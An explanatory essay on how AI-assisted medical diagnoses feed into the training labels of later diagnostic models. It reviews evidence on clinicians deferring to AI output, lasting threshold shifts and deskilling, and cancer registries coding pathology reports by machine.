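# Feedback loops when AI-assisted diagnoses become the training labels of later models

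## How a diagnosis becomes a training label

Doctors increasingly read scans, slides and recordings alongside the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Their diagnoses go into patients' records and then into the archives and registries where developers look for training examples for the next system. A diagnostic model can therefore learn partly from answers that an earlier model helped to produce, which researchers call a feedback loop. The loop is hardest to notice when the boundary between healthy and diseased, or between mild and severe disease, is a matter of judgement, because a model can then shift that boundary without any single diagnosis looking like a mistake.

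Suppose a pathologist is examining a biopsy from a polyp. The cells are abnormal but not cancerous, and the pathologist must grade the abnormality as low or high. Alone, the pathologist would lean slightly towards low, but the hospital's AI system marks the slide "high grade". The pathologist looks again, finds that reading defensible and signs the case out as high grade. Two years later, a company trains a new model on several thousand slides from the hospital's archive, using the signed-out grades as labels. This slide is included as an example of high-grade disease, although the pathologist would have leaned towards low grade without the AI.

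The recorded grade has become a label, which is the diagnosis, grade or outcome that developers attach to a case and treat as the right answer in training. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and retraining repeats this with newer records. A generation is one cycle of training a model, using it in practice and training the next model on the resulting records. The polyp's label is an AI-assisted diagnosis, meaning the clinician had seen an AI system's output for that case. If the software had been down that day, the polyp would have been an AI-free case.

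Many models score how suspicious or severe a case is, then classify it as positive or high grade if the score reaches a threshold. Human readers use thresholds too, though they rarely write them down. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a reader or model classifies as positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of truly negative cases classified as positive. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. The reference standard is the method whose answer counts as correct when deciding which cases are "truly" positive.

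Real readers can differ widely in how readily they call a case positive. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (2026), seven reviewers looked for prolonged seizure activity in brain-wave recordings. Their majority vote served as the reference standard and identified eight positive cases. One reviewer caught all eight but also flagged 13.9% of the negative cases, while another caught only one and raised no false alarms. The AI algorithm caught seven, with a false-positive rate of 6.1%. Eight positive cases are too few to estimate detection rates precisely, but the two reviewers' results are consistent with very different thresholds.

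The result of the vote also depended on who voted. Removing the reviewer who had caught all eight positive cases reduced the count to three, while removing the reviewer who had caught one left it at eight. One reviewer's sensitivity was 75% when measured against a vote that included their own ballot, but 60% when their ballot was left out. An AI system gains the same kind of advantage if the people who supply the reference standard have seen its output. A reference standard is independent if neither the AI being trained or tested nor any of that AI's predecessors has influenced the answers.

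### Why the line can move

Some conditions are either present or absent, such as a particular mutation, but abnormal cells range from slightly odd to plainly malignant. Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch, two American physicians, discussed what this means for AI in a 2019 commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Healthcare IT News reported their view that "what constitutes cancer" has no single right answer, since doctors care about how a tumour develops over time and whether it will cause symptoms. A slide shows one moment of that process. Adamson explained in Cancerworld that training a model to match pathologists' interpretations does not resolve the lack of a gold standard behind them. He and Welch suggested giving up the strict division into "cancer" and "not cancer".

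A model trained on such interpretations takes its threshold from its labels. If the pathologists who labelled an archive called lesions high grade from about 60 upwards on a 0-to-100 scale of suspicion, the model that best fits the archive will also have a threshold of about 60. If they had instead followed an AI system with a threshold of 50, a model that fits the archive well would have a threshold of 50. Only the lesions between 50 and 60 would be labelled differently, and a reasonable pathologist could have called any one of them either way.

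Diagnostic labels were unreliable even before AI was involved. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment*, a 2025 review of gynaecological cancers, notes that pathologists grade endometrial cancer inconsistently and that this inconsistency may pass into training labels. *The problem with the 'truth'* (2026), on endometriosis, makes the general point that a model learns to reproduce the mistakes in the labels it is trained on. Label errors can also make a model look worse than it is. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2024) examined a national screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes. The screening model did much worse there than in the laboratory, but correcting errors in the human labels closed most of the gap.

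AI adds a shared bias to this old problem. When many pathologists disagree at random, their errors partly cancel in a large training set, and the model learns to predict something in between. A single AI system used across a hospital network pushes all their diagnoses in the same direction, and a larger archive does not cancel that bias. The problem is worse for labels that an AI system writes itself. A fixed set of these labels leaves a record that auditors can check, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), but its systematic errors may be hard to find.

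### Locked models, updates and new products

This problem is easiest to see in software that keeps learning while in use, though it isn't limited to such software. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (2020) describes a design of this kind in which the whole loop runs inside a single hospital. Radiologists judge the model's findings, a storage system keeps their corrected annotations, and a training server periodically collects these with the newest images to modify the model.

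A locked model keeps the parameters it had on release, so it gives the same output for the same image for as long as a hospital uses it. It doesn't learn from its own outputs, but its developer can use them to train later versions. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* (2022) describes a skin-pathology model called Mihm and a tool that exports its predictions together with dermatopathologists' labels, so that routine cases can help train later releases. The export also records whether each slide's data came from a dermatopathologist or from the AI, information that many archives lack.

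At least one clinical laboratory has run into this loop when retraining an algorithm already in clinical use. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews work by Day and colleagues, who call the problem a label feedback loop and trace it to the algorithm's success. The algorithm is probably the one described in Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *New AI-augmented test refines kidney stone analysis*, since several of the same people built that test. It uses a kidney stone's infrared spectrum to identify what the stone is made of, and Mayo Clinic analyses more than 90,000 stones a year. Under the older manual process, one technologist interpreted the spectrum and a second had to agree. If technologists now mostly accept the algorithm's reading, fewer new labels come from people working without it, which would explain how its success could make new labels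 less useful for retraining.

The loop can also close through a different company's product, as it did with the polyp. The second model learns from grades that the first one influenced, even though the first model stays locked and its maker never sees the archive. Even a newly built dataset may start from an AI's answers. For the training cases in *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* (2026), a general-purpose model named MedSAM drafted outlines of tumours, junior doctors corrected them and expert radiologists finalised them. Two experts drew the outlines for the test cases from scratch, which kept MedSAM's influence out of the test labels but not the training labels. Another pipeline, for marking lesions in photographs of the retina, always shows clinicians an AI's draft first. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026), which describes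 the pipeline, acknowledges that clinicians may anchor on a draft that is confident and wrong. A hospital that buys a product trained on such data will not see from the software how the labels were made. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* therefore advises recording the source of every label and asking vendors where theirs came from.

Never updating a model also has drawbacks. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) compared frozen and updated models using 31,269 records of intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. One model was trained on the earliest records to predict death and then frozen, while others were updated every year. With clean labels, the updated model ranked patients by risk much better than the frozen one. In a simulated feedback loop, where a false prediction of death could change a survivor's label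 to a death, the frozen model did better. A hospital facing such a loop may make its model worse by updating it, but without updates the model never gets as good as it could be. Because the label changes were simulated, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does in hospitals.

### The argument for a persistent shift

The worry about AI-assisted labels comes down to an argument with four premises.

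1. The AI's output shifts some of the diagnoses that clinicians make.
2. Hospitals store the shifted diagnoses, and developers reuse them as labels.
3. The next model learns the shift along with everything else in the labels.
4. Nothing independent of the AI pulls the labels back towards the patient's true condition.

Therefore the shift persists from one generation to the next, or grows.

Any of the four can fail. Clinicians might overrule the AI whenever it is wrong, though pathologists may rely too heavily on a model where lesions range subtly from benign to invasive (*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, 2025). The kind of shift the AI causes also matters. Trainee radiologists who change a mammogram's category after seeing AI output may have recognised a real lesion or simply become more suspicious in general, and *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence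 on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) leaves that question to future studies. Registries and archives might also keep AI-assisted diagnoses separate from the rest.

The least controversial step is that models learn what is in their labels, and they may learn it about individuals as well as about disease in general. Developers routinely deploy medical models on the same population that supplied the training data. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) shows that a model's later predictions for a patient shift towards the state of health in that patient's old records, an effect that weakens with time but can last for decades. If the patient with the polyp comes back, a model trained on the "high grade" label might be more likely to predict disease for that person in particular. This is an inference, because the finding concerns old records in general and not AI-assisted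 ones.

The effect of the feedback loop depends most on whether doctors independently correct the model's errors. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes a healthcare company that trains a model on doctors' diagnoses because finding out each patient's true condition would cost too much. The company then judges the model by how well it matches those same diagnoses. If the model misleads doctors and the next version is trained on their diagnoses, performance can get worse with each version. If doctors improve on the model's suggestions, the same process produces better models each time. The company cannot tell which is happening, because the model agrees with the labels in both cases.

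So the loop has no built-in direction. A shift that persists could be an improvement, if the first model detected something that doctors used to miss. The premises also give more reason to expect a shift to persist than to grow. If the second model reproduces its labels exactly and readers follow it exactly, the threshold stays at 50, where the first model put it. For the threshold to keep falling, each generation has to lower it further, for instance by raising new false alarms that readers again accept. Readers who only partly follow the AI move the threshold back towards their own judgement.

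### Four mechanisms behind one name

The phrase "feedback loop" covers several different processes. In label contamination, a model's output changes the recorded label but not the patient's true condition. A prediction can also change the treatment and therefore the patient's outcome, so the record is accurate but doesn't show what would have happened without the model. In selective verification, doctors give the confirming test, such as a biopsy, mainly to cases the AI flagged, so disease it missed tends to go unrecorded. Model collapse is the loss of rare content and variety when developers repeatedly train generative models, which produce text or images, on model-generated data.

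The usual medical definition of a feedback loop describes label contamination. Hasanzadeh and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025, quoted in O'Hanlon's *The Self-Fulfilling Algorithm*, 2026) use "feedback loop bias" for cases where "clinicians consistently adopt AI recommendations, when inaccurate", so that later training cycles capture and reinforce those labels. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* described the same loop in 2023, in which clinicians accept wrong advice and the algorithm relearns the mistake. Both versions assume that someone could say which recommendations were wrong. Nobody can say that for the polyp, at least not from the slide. A threshold that drifts through such cases fits the definition badly, even though it may alter the treatment of many patients.

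Researchers sometimes motivate their work with one mechanism but simulate another. Adam and colleagues begin with a patient whom a model wrongly predicts will die. The doctors believe the prediction and give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction has changed the outcome, and the label "died" is correct. The paper's simulation, however, relabels survivors as deaths, which is label contamination. Checking the labels against what happened to the patients would reveal the relabelled survivors but no error in the record of the patient who died. A model that works well can also change outcomes. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) points out that successful tools improve treatment, and that retraining on the improved results may then remove useful signals.

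The distinction from model collapse is also unclear. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found that labels written by large language models can silently bias the models trained against them once developers treat those labels as fixed truth. It presents this as related to model collapse, but the problem it describes is closer to wrong labels passing from one model to another, which can happen without the loss of variety seen in model collapse.

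These processes can look alike in a hospital's own figures. Suppose the share of polyps diagnosed as high-grade rises after the AI system arrives. Pathologists may have adopted the system's lower threshold for a high-grade diagnosis, endoscopists may be sampling more of the polyps that an AI flags as suspicious, or the software may be helping pathologists see real disease they used to miss. Regrading the same slides without the AI would help show whether the endoscopists' sampling caused the rise, because the high grades should then mostly stand. It would not distinguish an adopted threshold from a real improvement, since some of the high grades would revert to low in both cases. To tell those two apart, the hospital would need to know how such polyps develop over time.

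## How far readers move towards the AI's answer

The argument for a persistent shift starts with the claim that an AI system's output changes some of clinicians' diagnoses. Reader experiments leave little doubt that it does, but the size of the change varies widely, as does how much of it remains after the AI is removed.

Working with an AI can change a reader's diagnoses in three ways, and only the first stops when the AI is turned off. The reader may defer to the AI on one case but judge the next case without it as before. The reader's own threshold for calling a case diseased may move, which also changes diagnoses made without the AI. Or the reader may lose unaided skill and become worse at telling diseased from healthy cases at any threshold.

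The adoption weight measures how far, from 0 to 1, a reader's diagnosis moves from the reader's own judgement to the AI's answer. In the earlier example, pathologists working alone called lesions high grade from 60 upwards, and the AI's threshold was 50. With a weight of 0 the pathologists stay at 60, with a weight of 1 they move to 50, and with a weight of 0.5 their new threshold is 55. If h is the reader's own answer, a the AI's answer, d the recorded diagnosis and w the weight, then

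d = (1 − w)h + wa, and so w = (d − h) / (a − h).

Simulations of the feedback loop assume a value for w, often under the name of trust, but experiments can estimate it. Most diagnoses are categories rather than numbers, so the estimate usually comes from the share of cases given each diagnosis. If readers alone call 20% of a set of slides high grade, the AI calls 50% high grade, and readers using the AI call 35% high grade, the readers have moved 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, so w is 0.5. The average would also be 0.5 if half the readers copied the AI and the other half ignored it.

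To find h, the experimenter needs the same cases read without AI, either by the same people some weeks apart or by a comparable group. The AI must also be wrong some of the time, because when it is right and the reader would have been right without it, the final diagnosis doesn't show whether the reader followed the AI.

### Deferring to a wrong answer

In a recent paired study of breast screening, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed, and on these the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI's sensitivity on those cancers was zero by definition, so the readers moved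 32 of a possible 71 points, which gives a weight of about 0.45. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases, so the readers may have searched them less thoroughly.

On false alarms, by contrast, readers moved away from the AI's apparent answer, so the formula gives a negative weight. Their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39% on 14 mammograms without cancer that the AI had wrongly flagged. The AI displayed every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a mark with a low score may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, none with a score above 35. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when reading it without the AI, but only two did with the AI.

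In both groups of cases, the readers called fewer mammograms positive when they had the AI, which is consistent with a higher threshold for calling a case positive. Labels from the AI-assisted round would contain fewer false alarms but also miss more cancers. However, the experiment was a small pilot, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a screening programme would tolerate. The AI-assisted round also always came second, so the AI's effect can't be separated from the effect of reading the cases a second time.

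In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience to assign BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown invented suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

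According to Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologists never read without the suggestions, so h is missing. A rough estimate is still possible with some assumptions. Suppose a radiologist alone would be right in a share u of cases, and gives way to the suggestion in a share w of the cases where the two differ. The radiologist is then correct in u + w(1 − u) of cases when the suggestion is right, and in u(1 − w) when it is wrong. The difference is w, whatever the value of u. This gives weights of about 0.60 for the inexperienced radiologists, 0.57 for the moderately experienced and 0.37 for the very experienced.

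This calculation assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder to read than the others. If radiologists follow good advice more readily than bad, the result is an average of the different weights they give to each. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have led them to trust the AI more than they would trust a real product. Even so, the very experienced readers deferred to the AI often enough to affect the labels in an archive.

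Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high. An AI system that overcalls disease might therefore shift labels most in departments where junior doctors write many of the reports.

### Readers who overrule the AI

Experiments designed around wrong AI answers can make readers seem more likely to follow the AI than they are in daily work. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues studied biopsies of the larynx and found that eight pathologists disagreed with the AI's prediction in 32% of cases on average. About 30% of those disagreements corrected an AI mistake. The AI misclassified three high-grade precancerous lesions as invasive cancer, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three.

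The best evidence from routine practice comes from prostate biopsies. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) followed the introduction of a commercial AI system at three English hospitals. In one phase, pathologists at two of the hospitals had to lock their own report before they could open the AI's output. The AI and the pathologist gave different grades in 114 of 281 cancers, yet pathologists changed only 21 of 386 reports after seeing the AI's output. Nineteen of those changes altered the grade, twelve upwards and seven downwards, and only nine of the new grades matched the AI's.

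That points to a much lower adoption weight than in the mammography experiments, probably well below 0.2. The setting and procedure may explain part of the difference, since these were specialist centres, the pathologists had already committed to an answer, and larger disagreements went to a second pathologist. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends forming a reading before opening the AI's output, as the easiest protection against anchoring on it.

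Pathologists in a later phase could consult the AI whenever they liked. At each of the three hospitals, the mix of grades did not differ significantly from the mix before the AI was introduced. This suggests there was no large shift, but the comparison involved different patients and only 76 to 257 cancers per hospital in each phase, so it could have missed a small change in the threshold.

Locking the report before the AI's output appears doesn't guarantee an unaided reading either. One pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a special stain to check. Knowing that the AI's output would follow, the pathologist ordered the stain only after the AI had flagged the area. The final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. Any calculation of the adoption weight would count the initial report of "benign" as the pathologist's unaided judgement,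 even though expecting the AI's output had already affected it.

In some experiments, readers benefited from the AI with little sign of harm. The Radiological Society of North America described a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With the AI, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at regions that contained real lesions. There was no evidence of a change in their average sensitivity or specificity. Pesapane points to a study published a week after the Taib paper, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards the level of breast specialists.

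These results are consistent with the experiments with wrong AI answers. When the reader and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, one of them is right. If the AI is right in most of the cases where the reader switches to the AI's answer, AI assistance makes the labels more accurate overall. The labels can still get worse for the kind of case that the AI usually gets wrong.

### Less noise or a shared error

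Developers often judge labels by how well independent readers agree, and AI assistance nearly always improves that agreement. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020), 14 pathologists and trainees graded 100 biopsies alone, then again with an AI system at least three months later. Their agreement rose from 0.737 to 0.859 on a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large differences in grade lower the score more than small ones.

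Agreement between readers can rise whether their labels get better or worse. Suppose ten pathologists look at a slide that is truly high grade, and six call it high while four call it low. Just under half of the possible pairs of pathologists agree. If an AI persuades all ten to give the same answer, every pair agrees, whether they all correctly call the slide high grade or all wrongly call it low grade. Telling these two cases apart requires a reference standard from outside the group.

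Bulten and colleagues compared readers' grades with two reference standards. With the AI's help, readers' agreement with the consensus of three specialists rose from 0.799 to 0.872, while the AI alone scored 0.854. On 87 biopsies that an international panel had graded in 2015, before the AI was trained, 12 of the readers improved from 0.733 to 0.786. Much of the convergence was therefore towards better grades. Agreement between readers rose by more than agreement with the specialists, but this alone does not show that the readers came to share an error. Both readers' random errors reduce their agreement with each other, so that agreement rises more when those errors shrink.

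The improvement depended on how well each reader scored without the AI. Of the ten who had scored below the AI, nine did better with it. None of the four who had scored above it improved, though their losses were tiny. Readers also misjudged how much the AI influenced them. Eleven of the 14 said they had used its feedback, but eight expected no improvement from it. Because the unaided reading always came first, practice may have contributed to the gains.

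In the larynx experiment, which randomised the order of the readings, the pathologists' diagnoses varied less with the AI, but some of their errors matched the AI's. Agreement between the eight pathologists rose from 0.616 to 0.736, and their sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8%. They missed cancer 35 times with the AI, compared with about 54 times without it. In 19 of those 35 misses the AI was also wrong, and all 19 were on the same six slides. On four of those six slides, some of the pathologists diagnosed cancer correctly when they read without the AI.

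For a training set, 19 errors on six slides are worse than 19 scattered ones. When several pathologists label the same slide, the majority usually outvotes a scattered error, but the majority itself can be wrong if errors cluster on one type of slide. The slides here had features in common, such as tissue cut at an angle, crushed tissue or cancer growing beneath a normal surface. A model trained on those labels could learn that such slides show no cancer.

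The AI had reported low confidence on all six. Across the whole experiment, AI assistance raised agreement with the expert labels from 0.731 to 0.809 when the AI's confidence was high, and made almost no difference when it was low. The less experienced pathologists still followed some of the low-confidence predictions, including predictions of a mild lesion or healthy tissue when the correct diagnosis was invasive cancer. If an archive stored the AI's confidence alongside the diagnosis, developers could at least find such cases later.

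### What stays after the AI is gone

In all the cases so far, the reader could see the AI's answer. An experiment with students suggests that readers may not go back to their old habits as soon as it disappears, so switching the AI off for a sample of cases may not be enough to give a hospital clean labels.

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue. Each image contained 2,500 cells in two colours, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was in the majority. Half the students worked alone, and the other half saw a simulated AI's suggestion for each of 60 images. The suggestions were right for 50 images and wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. The students received no feedback on their answers.

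An image should count as dark when more than half its cells are dark, but the AI's mistakes amounted to using a threshold somewhere between 30% and 40%. On the images it got wrong, students using the AI made errors 35% of the time, compared with 1% in the control group, a weight of about 0.34. Students who made more errors also tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

Then both groups classified 25 new images without AI. The students who had used it still misclassified 26% of the images with 40% dark cells, while the control group again misclassified 1%. About three quarters of the effect remained. The new images included some with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and had not appeared while the AI was in use. The AI group classified 76% of these as the AI's threshold implied, compared with 39% in the control group. They had apparently learned a new boundary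 and applied it to unfamiliar images.

The effect of good advice also lasted. After the AI was removed, the AI group made almost no errors on the remaining images, compared with an error rate of 2% in the control group, although the task left little room for improvement. A doctor who learns from an accurate system could similarly produce better labels even when working without it.

It is uncertain how far this applies to practising doctors. The students were about 20 years old on average, and the disease was made up. The unaided images came straight after the assisted ones, so we don't know whether the new boundary would have lasted even a week. An experienced pathologist has years of cases to set against an AI's suggestions, but when grading a borderline polyp has no explicit rule to check by looking, as the students did.

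Vicente and colleagues cite Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot's work as further evidence that people take on an AI's bias. Glickman and Sharot studied feedback loops between people and AI in perceptual, emotional and social judgements, where a small bias may grow as each side learns from the other. Readers who only partly follow an AI dilute its bias, but the next model could strengthen it again. If 76% of the students' labels for the evenly mixed images were the same, and a model had to choose one label for such images, its best guess would always be the majority label.

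### Loss of unaided skill

The main evidence on whether doctors become less skilled after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

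The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, but these were too rare to compare precisely.

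This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised one, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjusting for age and sex, but the adjustment could not remove unrecorded differences. Zhou's 2025 commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects detection. It was also unclear whether all the later patients had been assigned to days without AI purely by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and underlying trends as possible explanations. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

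A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the before-and-after difference almost vanished after adjusting for which endoscopist did each examination. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in that group.

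The Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, is among those suggesting this. If they are right, the loss would be greatest in the hospitals most likely to produce training data, where doctors alternate between assisted and unassisted work.

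Even if the Polish result is entirely due to the AI, the endoscopists may have come to rely on its alerts and searched less carefully without them, rather than adopting its threshold. The detection rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't count false alarms. They would also affect labels differently. A borderline polyp with the wrong grade stays in the archive, where someone can re-examine the slide, but an adenoma that nobody noticed leaves no slide, and the colonoscopy is recorded as normal.

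A colonoscopy or biopsy read with the software off may still reflect what the reader learned, or stopped doing, while using it, and is therefore not always independent of the AI. To use such cases as a comparison, a hospital would need to know how long each reader had worked with the AI. Readings from before the hospital adopted the AI avoid this problem, but they become out of date as patients, equipment and grading rules change.

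## How AI-assisted diagnoses enter records, registries and datasets

The second premise is that hospitals store the shifted diagnoses and developers reuse them as labels. The first part is easy to support, because hospitals keep the diagnoses their doctors sign, whether or not an AI system was in use at the time. The second part depends on how a diagnosis gets from the record to the training set. A second AI often processes the diagnosis along the way, and in some datasets the label is a machine-generated reading that no doctor has confirmed.

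### From a signed report to a label

The polyp's grade is in a pathology report, which is mostly free text. A company that wants to train a grading model first has to extract the grade from the text, which it can now do with a language model.

In *One state, many questions* (2026), a language model filled in a 17-field form for each of 8,138 pathology reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research collection of tumours. It had to back every value with a word-for-word quotation, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the report. A model from a different company extracted the same information from 320 of the reports. Where both models gave a value for a categorical field, they agreed on 97% to 100% of reports, and they contradicted each other in 8 of 1,100 comparisons.

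These checks cover the step from report to label. A quotation can prove that the pathologist wrote "high grade", but nobody checked the grade against the slide. This matters less for this collection than it might, because most of the tumours date from before pathologists had AI assistance. If a developer ran the same extraction on a hospital's recent archive, the extraction would copy grades that AI had shifted as accurately as any others.

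Reports also omit findings. The grade appeared in 67% of these reports, necrosis (dead tissue) in 20% and infiltrating immune cells in 3%. A report that doesn't mention a finding provides no label for it, so an AI can influence a training set by prompting pathologists to mention a finding. If the prompts appear only on slides where the AI has detected necrosis, the archive will gain labels mainly for the kind of necrosis the AI can detect.

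Some developers skip the extraction and train on exported images together with their whole reports. *CLASP* (2026) trains a report-writing model this way on breast cancer slides from the same collection, then scores the model's reports against separate clinical records not used in training. When a language model read the original reports for the same comparison, its answers matched the clinical records in 76% to 95% of cases, depending on the item. Some mismatches may be the language model's misreadings, and others may be real differences between a patient's report and clinical record.

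An AI may also have drafted the text that developers extract labels from. Some hospitals use software that drafts consultation notes for the clinician to correct and sign. If the hospital keeps only the signed version, a developer can't tell which parts the clinician wrote, accepted after reading, or overlooked. The risk is probably greater for a list of past conditions than for the main diagnosis, since a clinician may sign the list without judging each item. The effect on models trained on such notes is partly a question of model collapse.

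### Registries that code by machine

Cancer registries collect information on all the cancers diagnosed in a region. In the United States, the National Cancer Institute's SEER programme (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results) covers about 48% of the population. Its registries receive most pathology reports as narrative text, which they need to convert into codes for the tumour's site, histology (type), behaviour (such as benign or malignant) and the side of the body it is on. The institute and the US Department of Energy developed software to do this coding in a project called MOSSAIC.

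The registries' manual, SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), describes a workflow in which one model first decides whether a report concerns a cancer that the registry has to count. If not, the system uses the report to update the patient's information, and the report leaves the workflow. Some registries delete such reports automatically but can keep a random sample for checking. If the cancer has to be counted, a second model tries to code the report. When the model's confidence in the whole report is high, the software enters the codes itself. When its confidence is high for each field but lower for the whole report, the software codes some reports and sends a random sample to people.

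The remaining reports go to a person, but the model can still influence the codes that person enters. For each field, the screen shows up to three of the model's predictions, ranked by confidence, and the coder can click on one or enter something else. The manual warns that all three may be wrong. Coders may be harder to sway than radiologists reading a mammogram, because they have the pathologist's words and written rules to apply. However, they see the model's suggestions on the reports that were difficult for it to code.

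The share of reports coded without human involvement has grown, though the public figures are a little old. In a 2024 presentation, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) reported a share of 23% to 27%, with more than 98% accuracy, in 19 registries. It estimated that this saved about 14,000 hours of work a year, and it aimed to reach 50% by the end of 2024. In a September 2024 talk, *AI in Medicine*, Hanson (2024) reported about 32%, or some 270,000 reports, in 22 registries, though a later slide still gave 23% to 27%. The December 2025 manual gives an accuracy above 97% but no share.

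That accuracy applies only to the reports the model was confident enough to code. Hanson reports that, on histology, the production model scored 79 out of 100 on a measure dominated by common cancers, but 33 when every type counted equally. Rare cancers are therefore more likely to need human coding, and the codes the software enters alone will come mostly from common, clearly described cancers.

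These codes can become training data for later models. The registries own the data used for the models, according to HHS's entry in a US government inventory, *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*. The coding model was trained on 2.5 million reports dated 1999 to 2023, according to Hanson. Registries began testing it in live use in August 2021, so some were already using the software for about the last two years of that period. Hanson doesn't say how many of the reports it had helped to code.

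Developers usually take the label from the registry's combined record of a tumour rather than from the code on a single report, which limits the damage from a wrong code. *Development of message passing-based graph convolutional networks for classifying cancer pathology reports* took labels for six items from the combined record, including the tumour's grade. NCI's presentation gives an average of about 3.6 source records per case, so a wrong code on one report may be outvoted or corrected when staff combine them. Hanson describes these case labels as a manually annotated gold standard. How well that describes recent cases depends on how often staff change a code that the software has already entered.

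*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct route from a model's output to later training data. Specialists reviewed about 10% of the machine-coded reports, comparing each with the software's top-ranked answer. If they disagreed, they entered the correct diagnosis and highlighted the words that supported it. The researchers then trained new models on 87,252 reports with such highlights. Certified registrars had assigned all the labels by hand, so the new models did not learn directly from the earlier model's codes. But only reports that the earlier model had coded confidently could enter the review, so it still affected which reports the new models were trained on.

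### A wrong code or a changed diagnosis

Coding errors and shifts in diagnosis can both put wrong grades in a registry. Suppose pathologists using an AI system grade 1,000 polyps, and the AI leads them to grade 50 as high instead of low. If a registry then codes the reports with 98% accuracy, about 20 polyps get a code that doesn't match their report, and an auditor could find all of them by rereading the reports. The 50 shifted polyps are recorded as high grade in their reports, and nearly all of them are coded the same way in the registry, so the auditor would count those codes as correct.

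Finding the 50 would require grading the slides again without the AI, which a registry that holds only reports can't do. The accuracy figures for SEER's software therefore provide almost no evidence about label contamination by diagnostic AI. They do show that registries transfer most of the diagnoses in these reports faithfully, as the second premise requires.

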